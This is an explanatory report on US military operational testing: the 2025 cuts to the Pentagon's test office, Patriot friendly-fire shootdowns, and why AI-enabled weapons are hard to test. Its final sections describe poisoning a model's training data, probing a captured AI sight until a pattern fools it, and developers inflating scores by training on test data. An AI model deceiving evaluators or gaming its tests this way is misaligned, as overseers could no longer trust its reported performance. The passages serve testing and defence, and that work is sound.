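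Neither GAO nor the test office measured the time that programs spend preparing for tests, which includes writing the plan, waiting for approval, instrumenting the vehicles and training the crews. If the schedule allows 18 months for this work and the program takes 18 months, it has not slipped, but the troops have still waited. No one has compared similar programs with more and less operational testing either, which would be the best way to find out how much longer troops wait because of it. The available evidence suggests that disputes and botched tests explain only a small part of the Pentagon's delays, but it does not show that the planned testing is as short as it could be.

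### Testing earlier

If most of the lost time goes on repairing faults, the obvious remedy is to find and fix them sooner. Program offices are partly to blame for the delay. DOT&E has complained that many enter operational testing with serious problems that earlier tests had already found. DOT&E later began to require an operational assessment, a smaller and earlier trial, before the decision to start initial production. It argued that problems are cheaper to fix at that point, and cited $58 billion that the Pentagon had spent over two decades on programs it then cancelled.

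In December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with how successful companies develop products. The companies build a simple working version, try it with users, improve it and repeat. They also use a digital twin, which is a detailed virtual copy of the product, and a digital thread, which links data from its design, production and testing. GAO found this sort of repeated testing mainly in the Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases. The rules for major programs and the middle-tier pathway, which account for most weapons spending, largely lacked it.

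GAO also looked at eight programs, and in nearly half of them officials had not asked testers for advice when they wrote the acquisition strategy, which sets out how the program will develop and buy the weapon. This can cause long delays later. If the contract does not entitle the government to the manufacturer's data and models, testers have to ask for them afterwards, and Air Force officials told GAO that these negotiations had sometimes taken an extra year. Navy testers said that most programs approach them early, but that others put off coordinating with them while they work through technical problems.

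GAO made 13 recommendations. It asked the Pentagon's central testing officials, the Air Force, the Army and the Navy each to do three things: involve testers in the acquisition strategy, plan repeated tests that use digital twins, and write agreements that keep users involved throughout. It also asked the Pentagon's acquisition office to put early advice from testers into its own rules.

The Pentagon and the services agreed with seven recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the one on user agreements and planned instead to recommend that managers invite people from the fleet onto their test planning teams. All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, according to GAO. The Pentagon and the Air Force expected to revise their testing policies by the end of 2026, and the Army and Navy by the end of 2027. The acquisition rules were due by January 2028.

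It is less clear how much time the changes would save, because GAO compared the wording of policies and did not measure whether programs that follow these practices finish sooner. Companies can also correct a product after its first customers complain, but that is a worse option for the military, whose users may be in combat when they discover a flaw. In November 2025, after GAO had sent the Pentagon its draft, the Secretary of Defense ordered a faster acquisition system with less oversight of testing. GAO did not assess whether the Secretary's changes would solve the problems it had found.

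### Can testers share a test and still judge it independently?

A more ambitious idea would merge developmental and operational testing. The Army could, for example, send its carrier up a long hill with an ordinary infantry crew at the controls and sensors in the gearbox. Engineers would learn how hot the oil gets, operational testers would learn whether the crew notices the warning light, and the Army would pay for one event instead of two. Amy Henninger, the test office's director, and the office's annual report for fiscal year 2025 both support closer integration, though in different forms. In 2023, a test official in the Pentagon's research office proposed testing continuously from the moment the military identifies a need, but GAO found that continuous testing was not yet in policy or practice.

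Sharing data does little harm to an independent verdict, and withholding it can waste months. Air Force test officials told GAO that testers used to hold their findings until the final report was signed, so engineers learned of faults late. Christie had tried to deal with this in 2002 with a policy, set out in his DOT&E report, that testers release valid data to everyone who needed it in nearly real time but could withhold their evaluation until the end. The program office could then start repairs without getting a chance to bargain over the verdict. People with the same data can also reach different conclusions, as the Navy and the test office did when they drew very different reliability figures from the same minehunter trials.

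Sharing the event itself is riskier, because someone has to choose the conditions. A program office that is looking for faults will sensibly stop the carrier to replace a part, let the manufacturer's engineers help, and rerun a failed trial. Each of these makes the trial less like combat. If the operational testers count such runs towards their verdict, they may include successes that an infantry company would not have had on its own.

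The Joint Assault Bridge shows how this can happen. The Army first planned 40 launches and recoveries of the bridge in operational testing, then cut them to 36 and proposed to make up the difference in developmental tests. According to GAO, the test office replied that developmental runs did not reduce the need for at least 65 runs under operational conditions. By the zero-failure rule, 36 straight successes would show with 90% confidence that the bridge fails no more than about 6% of the time, and 65 would lower that limit to about 3.5%. The Army eventually planned a combined test, followed two months later by a separate operational test with at least 66 runs.

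Repeated testing also makes results harder to combine, because the weapon keeps changing. The Marine Corps planned to test a new radar made with one semiconductor material, although about 80% of the radars it bought would contain another. Program officials thought the difference was too small to matter. The test office insisted on testing the newer version because the change also required new software.

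Even very good early testing would miss some faults. DOT&E estimated that developmental tests could not have revealed about half of the effectiveness problems that operational tests first uncovered in fiscal year 2014, because those problems appeared only under realistic conditions. DOT&E has an interest in showing that operational tests are necessary. But its estimate also implies that developmental testers could have caught the other half, which is a strong argument for putting realistic conditions and ordinary users into tests much earlier.

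Integration therefore need not compromise the verdict if the independent office helps set the conditions, decides before the event which runs will count, and sees the failures as well as the successes. The test pathway that Congress ordered in December 2025 meets only some of these conditions, because the director gets the raw data but cannot insist on approving the test plan first.

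## How can a test office lose its independence while its legal powers remain?

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut more than half of its staff without changing the statute. Earlier opponents of the office had usually tried to change the law. A House committee tried to repeal the office's charter in 1995 and failed. A draft provision for fiscal year 2015 would have required the office to make sure its work did not needlessly delay programs or raise their costs. That provision also failed, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

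The office therefore kept its formal independence, meaning the legal protections that let the director refuse a weak test plan, demand data and report to Congress. But it lost much of its working capacity, meaning the people, expertise, rank, data and money it needs to use those powers. Suppose the Army proposes to test its carrier only on flat ground. The director can refuse to approve the plan, but the office needs someone who reads it closely, knows that gearboxes overheat on hills, and has time to argue with the Army. Otherwise the director will probably sign, and the approval will look the same as one that followed a careful review.

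The office's funding has the same weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* shows that Congress gives the office an appropriation separate from those of the services. But the Pentagon decides how much to request.

### Hegseth's order and the case for it

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025), Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. The office had seven days to send layoff notices to the other civilians, and its senior executives went on leave immediately. Contractors also had to leave within a week. The office could ask for some of them back after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. Hegseth also put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge.

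Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

The complaint about non-statutory functions has some merit. DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2025 lists several activities that a Pentagon directive assigns to the office, including software for choosing munitions, research on aircraft survivability and a centre that tests countermeasures. These may be useful, but an office whose main job is to judge weapons could perhaps do without them. However, the office still listed them as its own in March 2026, ten months after the order. By then it had lost many of the staff who did its statutory job of overseeing weapon programs.

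The claim that the office is redundant is weaker. The office does review trials that the service test agencies have already run, but Congress created it to do so. Officials told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the office is the only independent auditor of equipment across all the services.

In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times (2026), Hegseth made the case for speed more directly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that troops could have useful weapons sooner. The Predator is evidence for this view. But this view justifies cutting the test office only if the office causes much of the delay, and GAO's earlier review of the office's disputes with program offices suggested that it usually does not.

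The claimed saving of $300 million is hard to explain by the staff cuts alone. The order eliminated 96 authorised civilian posts and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), most of the contract staff, between 100 and 200 people. Even with generous guesses of $250,000 a year for each post and $500,000 for each of 200 contractors, the total would be $124 million. The rest would have to come from other contracts and activities. The magazine put the office's spending at about $388.8 million so far that fiscal year, so a saving of $300 million would remove most of what the office paid for.

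The Pentagon has not released the internal review. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for it within weeks, and her office's *Warren to Hegseth* (2025) questioned whether it existed. The Pentagon replied in August 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had taken part in an internal review. A year later, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross were still asking who had calculated the saving. According to Warren's office, they wrote that the Pentagon had given no justification for the reorganisation as of May 2026.

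The law requires the Pentagon to analyse the likely effects before it reduces its civilian workforce. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the department had not done this consistently for its 2025 reductions, which removed more than 78,000 employees. That finding covers the whole department, so the Pentagon may still have analysed the cuts to the test office.

Warren and Norcross also cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the planned national missile defence system. A statement in the CNN report denied this and attributed the cuts to "rooting out redundancies". The timing made people suspicious, but there is no public proof of retaliation.

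### How many people did the office lose?

Published figures for the office's staff differ because they cover different things. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of them were filled. Press reports at the time of the order gave a total of 94 people, which Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) breaks down into 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The difference between 106 and 82 civilians has no public explanation. Some people may have left between the two counts, since the Pentagon was encouraging its civilians to resign.

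The posts listed for May 2025 in the appendix to GAO's review of the reorganisation add up to yet another figure, 89. Military Times reports that the reorganisation abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defence and the other for strategy, policy and emerging technology. The appendix lists neither under its old name, which may explain most of the 37 missing posts.

The cut looks larger when measured in authorised civilian posts, which fell 76%, from 126 to 30, than in people, whose number fell by about half, from 94 to about 45. The office has since recovered some posts. The appendix shows 45 authorised civilian positions in January 2026, 64% below the original 126.

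| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The recovery has been uneven. The cyber unit is almost back to its old size, but the land unit, which would oversee the Army's carrier, has five of its former 19 posts.

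The staff shrank faster than the workload. Before the cuts, there were about two programs on the oversight list for every authorised civilian post. With 173 programs and 45 posts, there are now almost four. This measure is rough because some posts are administrative and programs vary widely in size, but it also leaves out the loss of contractors who used to help.

The office's action officers, who each oversee a set of programs, told GAO that they now had more programs, programs in fields they did not know well, or both. They said expertise was particularly lacking in electronic warfare. An expert on armoured vehicles cannot learn enough about jamming in the month before a test plan is due. GAO concluded that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

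### Rank, data and secure rooms

The order also lowered the rank of the people who argue with the services. The office's deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career civil servants, and ranked roughly with two-star generals. A deputy could therefore tell the head of the Army's carrier program, as an equal, that the program needed more trials.

Action officers from the grade below now serve as deputies on top of their existing jobs, with no formal authority over staff. According to Warren and Norcross's letter, GAO found that the old deputies' rank had contributed to the services' view that the office mattered. The old deputies also kept work going when directors changed. The current director told GAO of plans to make the new deputies supervisors but keep them at the lower grade.

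Rank does not change the legal force of a refusal to approve a test plan, but it probably matters in the many smaller disputes that never reach the director, such as whether a program office hands over its data this week or next month.

The director also depended on other people's work to use the right to data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the central collection of raw test data that the office used. When the Pentagon stopped the institute's contract, action officers lost access to the collection for about two months. Some of them were trying to take over programs from colleagues who had just been laid off, so they had neither the files nor the person who knew the program. The director still had the right to see every record, but the staff had no practical way to find and use many of them.

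GAO asked whether the Pentagon should build its own repository instead of relying on a contractor's. It also found that the office had lost some of the secure workspace where its staff may read classified material. The loss makes it harder for the office to oversee classified programs, which the public and most of Congress cannot check.

### Which programs left the oversight list?

The oversight list held between 237 and 266 programs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year. Many news reports instead give a drop from 251 to 152. According to POGO, these figures count the programs whose operational tests the office oversaw in May and August 2025, respectively. The figure of 173 also includes programs listed only for live-fire tests. The letters to Hegseth give the number of removals as both 94 and 99.

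On 5 August 2025 the Pentagon told Warren that the list had 251 programs. Two days later the office published a shorter list, dated 31 July. The timing annoyed members of Congress, and in the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Follow up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing* (2025), Warren and Norcross suggested that the Pentagon's answer was deliberately inaccurate. The person who wrote the answer may also not have known about the new list.

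Some removals were sensible. GAO found that programs left the list because testing was complete, the program had ended, the office had merged two entries, or the office no longer considered its oversight necessary. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, the office dropped the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb, after the Air Force used 14 of them against Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and they worked as intended. That combat use was about as realistic as an operational test can be.

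Other removals are harder to defend. The Army's new rifle left the list in the summer of 2025, months after Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that an Army captain had called its design "mechanically unsound". The Army said the rifle met strict standards for performance, safety and upkeep, but the test office had doubted its reliability. The office also stopped overseeing operational tests of the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which the Army wants as a partial replacement for its Black Hawk helicopters. The Army was trying to speed up that program before testing was complete, so the aircraft seems a particularly good candidate for outside review.

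Several missile-warning programs that might support Golden Dome left the list too. Warren and Norcross put planned spending on the removed programs at $74.5 billion or more. They asked in a letter whether the office had shortened its list to fit its smaller staff. The reasons GAO listed do not settle this, because "no longer necessary" could describe a program with few remaining risks or one that nobody had time to oversee. Staffing probably played some part, given such a large drop within about ten weeks of the order.

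The list includes only about one in seven middle-tier programs, although Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. Action officers told GAO they feared that the services could use the middle-tier pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but GAO did not report that any service had chosen it for that reason. IVAS was a middle-tier program, yet its most damaging results came from a test whose plan the office had approved.

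### The reports leave the public website

On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card for military staff, government employees and some contractors. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported at the end of August that the restriction was still in place.

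The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is plausible for future reports. Facts about a radar's range and its maintenance may each be harmless alone, but together they could help an enemy decide when to attack, and AI makes such combinations much easier to look for. The argument is much weaker for old reports, which foreign intelligence services have had years to download. POGO found that many of the files were still on the Pentagon's public website on 17 August, accessible to anyone who knew the address, and it published its own archive of them.

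POGO also argues that the removal appears to violate federal law. Section 139 does not require publication, but a separate statute requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must submit to Congress.

The office had already restricted its reports in another way after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it kept the annual report off its public website, although people could still get a printed copy. Thomas Christie, then the director, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work", but he favoured putting the reports back online.

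In late 2021 the office planned to mark its new reports as controlled unclassified information, a label for material that is not secret but that officials may not distribute freely. Responsible Statecraft reports that the office dropped the plan after a public backlash. In 2026 the office withdrew unlabeled reports that had been public for years.

The Pentagon did use the label to stop another report that summer. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) reports that the department blocked the public release of GAO's annual F-35 review, the first such block in about two decades of these reviews. Within a few weeks, outsiders had lost easy access to two of the best sources on the Pentagon's most expensive aircraft.

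Members of Congress can still read the test office's reports, but a service can more easily ignore a finding that only a few committees can read. The Navy's minehunter was in trouble for years and was cancelled only after the director's memo leaked. Some critics think the public reports had lost much of their value before 2025. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports no longer showed which weapons were winners and which were losers, as they had under Christie and Gilmore.

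### What has Congress done?

Congress responded to the order mainly by changing the law. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 amended section 139 to require an adequate budget request and let the director use federally funded research centres. Allowing the use of these centres reverses part of Hegseth's order, since the Institute for Defense Analyses runs one of them. But section 904 does not set a minimum number of staff, and the Secretary of Defense makes the first judgement about what budget is sufficient.

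The administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft. Warren and Norcross wrote that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting the requirements of section 904. The Pentagon seems unlikely to meet them after such a large cut, unless the office has been spending most of its money on work the law does not require.

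In the explanatory statement for the 2026 appropriations act, Congress also directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its work. The office had not done so by May 2026. A Senate committee requested, in a report, the review that GAO published on 30 June. GAO raised questions for Congress to consider but made no formal recommendations that the Pentagon would have to accept or reject. By the time the review was published, the office had begun analysing its own staff and workload, more than a year after the cuts.

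The House has also taken up the question of rank. Its version of the fiscal year 2027 defence authorisation bill has a section headed "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation", according to the contents listed by Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation. A provision in one chamber's bill does not restore the posts, and an authorisation act would not itself fund them.

### Have the cuts let a faulty weapon through?

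Introducing the 2025 annual report, Quade wrote that the office "has maintained its objectivity and independence". The report's verdicts give this some support, since they show no sign that the office had started to approve everything. It found 4 of 11 systems effective and 3 of 13 suitable, compared with 53% and 48% over the previous nine years. It found 6 of 12 survivable, up from 30%. These samples are too small to show that weapons had become worse.

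The office also approved 115 test plans and broader test strategies in fiscal year 2025, close to the average of 124 a year in GAO's earlier study. However, the fiscal year began in October 2024, so about eight months of it came before the order, and the number of approvals doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the plans.

Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, predicted that 30 people could not do everything the law requires, "especially the annual report". CBS News repeated the prediction in its coverage of the cuts. DOT&E (2026) later announced that it had submitted the report on 13 March, about six weeks after the legal deadline. The cuts, the long government shutdown the previous autumn, or both may have caused the delay.

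The loss of staff, rank and access to data is well documented, but the harm to troops is still a prediction. Action officers, who are in a good position to know but also have an interest in a larger staff, told GAO that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching units with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Military Times noted that GAO had not confirmed any case in which the office had missed a problem with a fielded weapon. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer, since the services would still conduct the tests.

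The lack of a known failure is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless. Many of the weapons that troops received in 2025 and 2026 went through their main tests before the order, and a carrier with a bad gearbox may serve for years before it has to climb a long hill in combat. If it then breaks down, investigators will have trouble showing that a larger office would have caught the fault. Better evidence would come from comparing the number of serious defects that troops later found in programs that left the oversight list with the number in similar programs that stayed on it. The services hold most of the data for such a comparison.

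## Why are AI-enabled weapons harder to test independently?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot used rules written by engineers, not machine learning, but it could classify a target and fire on it with very little human involvement. Investigators have published a good deal about what went wrong and what earlier tests had found.

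### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot's operators must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at very high altitude. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to confuse a friendly aircraft with a threat. Hawley was a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and led a review of the shootdowns. He had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, so he has some stake in showing that the warning was right.

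Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to the known threat from Iraq.

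The battery also failed to identify the aircraft as friendly. Air-defence units send a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder is supposed to reply. The Tornado's transponder did not reply, probably because its power supply had failed, and the cockpit gave no warning of the fault. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about the airspace.

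The Army had trained Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system. The British investigators thought that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. Hawley (2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a history of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users.

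On 2 April, Patriot destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, the command centre made the same mistake, and a second battery then seemed to confirm it. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But the second battery probably added little independent evidence, since it was the same kind of system tracking the same jet.

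Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference created a false track where there was no missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", not realising or not remembering that batteries in automatic mode would then fire at once. The interceptor looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the jet.

Patriot did well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the public summary of a study by the Pentagon's outside advisers, counted nine ballistic missiles in 30 days that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile.

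With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, Patriot's score depends heavily on the measure. The table uses three measures from *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's rules for operational tests of AI. The table treats each sortie and each missile as one object to classify, which is a simplification because a radar may detect the same aircraft many times.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
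|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of the missiles that Patriot engaged | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Precision: share of Patriot's targets that were missiles | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| Accuracy: share of all objects that Patriot treated correctly | 41,007 of 41,009 | 99.995% |

An official could truthfully quote only the accuracy and omit that nearly one in five of Patriot's engagements was against a friendly aircraft.

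### What earlier tests had shown

The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and that the board was "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" to fix it properly. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports a similar finding from an Army briefing, that crews in past tests and exercises in the region had positively identified too few aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former director of the test office, told the magazine that joint tests in the early 1990s had found communications problems when air-defence units tried to tell friend from foe.

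Hawley reports that a series of operational tests also showed Patriot misclassifying targets, but that developers did not fully fix the problem in later software and the Army did not work it into crew training. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes and never tested whether they could. Similarly, the test office had measured the poor reliability of the Navy's minehunter years before anyone acted on it.

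But the tests also had gaps. In May and June 1996, the Army ran an operational test of the software upgrade that gave Patriot its defence against anti-radiation missiles. DOT&E's *PATRIOT PAC-3 Missile System*, from its annual report for 1998, called the test successful but gave no figure for how often the software mistook aircraft for missiles. When the Army later tested the PAC-3, the newest version of Patriot, it had only one flight simulator. *PATRIOT/MEADS Combined Aggregate Program*, DOT&E's assessment for 2004, said this limited the testers to one battery at a time. They could not have seen two batteries and a command centre reinforcing each other's mistake. DOT&E suggested buying one or two more simulators and testing during exercises with many types of aircraft.

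After the war, the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from firing until an operator consents, as Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) explains. It also upgraded the software. In the operational test of that upgrade, Hawley found that friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still far too frequent. The request to release the software to units mostly left out the human errors and poor training that the test had exposed. In 2017 he was still reporting similar incidents in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

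### Learned behaviour and the choice of test data

Patriot's engineers could read the rule that had misclassified the Tornado. In machine learning, developers show a model many examples and correct its mistakes until it performs well, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which usually have no straightforward meaning. A small change in the input can also cause a large change in the output. If a model recognises a tank at 900 metres and at 1,100, testers cannot safely assume it will recognise one at 1,000.

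Suppose the Army fits its carrier with an AI-enabled sight that outlines enemy vehicles on the gunner's screen. The developer trained it mostly on pictures from summer exercises, and it recognises 98% of enemy vehicles in summer but only 70% in snow. If 90% of the test pictures show summer conditions and 10% show snow, the sight scores 95%. If the pictures are split evenly, it scores 84%. Whoever chooses the pictures can therefore strongly influence the verdict without falsifying any results.

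The program office could defend the first test by pointing out that the Army trains mostly in warm places, but a tester could reply that the next war may be in northern Europe. Patriot had a similar mismatch, since its criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide and its crews were facing Iraq's.

Developers can also make a test easier by training the system on it. If the training data include the test images or near copies of them, the score partly measures memorization. This can happen by accident when the developer and the tester draw on the same small stock of military images.

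### More combinations than anyone can try

The sight's performance might depend on the season, the time of day, the distance, the amount of dust, how much of the vehicle is visible, and its camouflage. If each of these six factors has three levels, there are 3⁶, or 729, combinations. Showing 90% reliability in each combination would take 22 straight successes, or about 16,000 trials in all, and a seventh factor with three levels would triple that total.

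Ordinary weapons also have to work in many conditions, but testers can often use physics to predict how they will perform in conditions that weren't tested. A shell that penetrates a steel plate at 1,000 metres will almost certainly penetrate it at 800. Nobody has an equally dependable theory of what a trained model will do between two tested conditions, so a gap in the test plan is more dangerous.

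With six factors at three levels each, testers can try every pair of levels at least once in 18 well-chosen trials. But 18 trials can cover at most 18 of the 27 combinations of any three factors, so they may miss a fault that appears only at dusk, in dust, with the vehicle half hidden. The Tornado's loss had more than three contributing causes, including a missile-like descent, a dead transponder, missing codes and missing communications equipment. A test plan that covered every pair of these conditions could easily have missed the combination of all of them.

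Simulation can cover many more combinations than live testing, but testers need live data to check the simulation, as they did with the national missile defence interceptors.

Since nobody can test everything, someone has to define the conditions in which the weapon is supposed to work. The program office might specify that a sight is for use in daylight, without snow, at more than 300 metres. Such limits can help crews know when not to rely on the sight. But the office could also set them after seeing where the sight fails, so that those failures fall outside the requirement. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for such systems are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable. If the requirement is to "recognise threats in most weather", a tester will struggle to judge whether the sight meets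 it.

### Enemies who adapt and models that outsiders cannot inspect

Suppose the sight recognises 95% of ordinary vehicles but only 20% of those under a certain kind of net. If one in a hundred test vehicles has the net, the sight's average score falls by less than one percentage point. An enemy that discovers the weakness can put the net on every vehicle, and the sight will then miss four out of five.

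A weapon's average performance across test conditions is a poor forecast of its performance against an enemy who can choose the conditions. Enemies have always done this with camouflage, but a trained model gives them more options. They might slip misleading pictures into its training data, or capture a sight that uses the model and try different patterns on it until one fools it.

The best test is to hire people to attack the model. They will usually find its weaknesses faster if they have its parameters, because they can then calculate which changes to a picture most affect the model's output. The developer may refuse to share the parameters because they are proprietary. This concern is reasonable, since the model may be the company's most valuable asset and a leak would help competitors and the enemy. But refusing also conceals any weaknesses, and an outsider cannot tell whether the developer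 cares more about protecting the model or hiding its flaws.

The government has the most leverage before it signs the contract, since negotiating for data and models afterwards can add a year.

### The operator is part of the weapon

If 2% of the sight's outlines are wrong, an alert gunner who catches 90% of these mistakes will act on a wrong outline 0.2% of the time. After weeks in which the sight has nearly always been right, a tired gunner may catch only 30%, which raises the rate sevenfold, to 1.4%, with no change in the software. A two-day test with fresh crews would probably miss most of this increase.

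Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review of Patriot, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. If the crew is also badly trained, the system is in practice fully automatic, even with someone at the controls.

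Still, Hawley accepts that some weapons need a lot of automation, because people would react too slowly to a large salvo of missiles. A crew that distrusts the system too much could let missiles through. Testers therefore need to find out whether operators overrule the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right.

Program offices and testers can argue about almost every part of such a test. If the crews are better trained than ordinary units, the weapon will look too good, and if they are worse trained, the program manager can fairly object. In the test of the upgraded Patriot software, the crews attended the planned training events but did not reach the required standard. Hawley thought this would undermine the validity of the results.

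Officials can also label a bad result a training problem and promise to deal with it later. Hawley found that this was the most common way to play down human errors in Patriot tests, and that the Army never addressed most of them. The Army's test procedures encouraged this by classifying soldiers' performance under supportability, separately from system performance. After a later Patriot test, Michael Gilmore, then the test office's director, wrote that the system needed "a higher level of operator expertise that exceeds the current Army training standard", according to Armed Forces Journal. Unless the Army raises that standard, the need for extra expertise is a fault in the weapon that troops will have.

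### Software that changes after the test

An operational test examines one version of the software. Suppose the developer updates the sight every month to deal with new vehicles and new camouflage, and each update has a 3% chance of introducing a serious fault. If the updates are independent, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is:

P(at least one serious fault) = 1 − (1 − 0.03)¹² = 31%

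The Army could not run a full operational test every month, because showing 99% reliability takes 230 straight successes, or 2,760 for twelve monthly updates. If a shorter automated test caught 80% of the serious faults, the chance that one reached the troops during the year would fall sharply, to about 7%. The Army could also stop updating the sight, but the sight would then keep its existing faults and the enemy could keep using the same net.

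Updates cause problems in ordinary software too, as they did on the F-35. But engineers can often isolate a change in ordinary code, while retraining a model can alter its response to any image. Two training runs on the same data may produce different models. Performance can also decline without an update, as battlefield conditions change and differ more from the training data.

Somebody must decide which updates are important enough to need a new test. A program manager with a schedule to keep has a strong reason to call an update minor, and will often be right. But nobody can be sure an update is minor without doing at least some of the testing that minor updates are allowed to skip.

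### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

The test office's director approved the manual in December 2024, less than six months before Hegseth's staff cuts. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition pathway, including the middle-tier one.

1. The testers and the program office write a test strategy with help from experts in AI. It must describe the data, the known limits of each model, the measures of performance, the plan for testing operators and machines together, and the plan for monitoring the system later.
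2. The testers work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to the training data, the model's structure and parameters, and the training method.
3. The testers set aside an independent test dataset. It must resemble real operations, include unfamiliar conditions, and share no example with the developer's data. The developer may not see it.
4. The testers may examine the model by itself, including how it behaves under attack and how much it varies between training runs.
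5. They must then test it inside the complete weapon with its users. They check whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and they assess the consequences of its errors.
6. Live-fire testers attack the AI with methods such as poisoned data and inputs designed to deceive it.
7. The testers automate what they can, record unexpected results, and explain why their evidence supports a judgement about the full range of operating conditions.
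8. After fielding, they help to monitor the system, detect changes in its data and return it to an earlier version if necessary. They test it again when it meets criteria that the program manager has set.

The independent dataset is the most valuable of these requirements. With one, the carrier's developer could not train the sight on the final test data, and the testers could include as much snow as they expected the Army to encounter. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the training data and the real environment. Testers would then notice if the test used almost only summer pictures.

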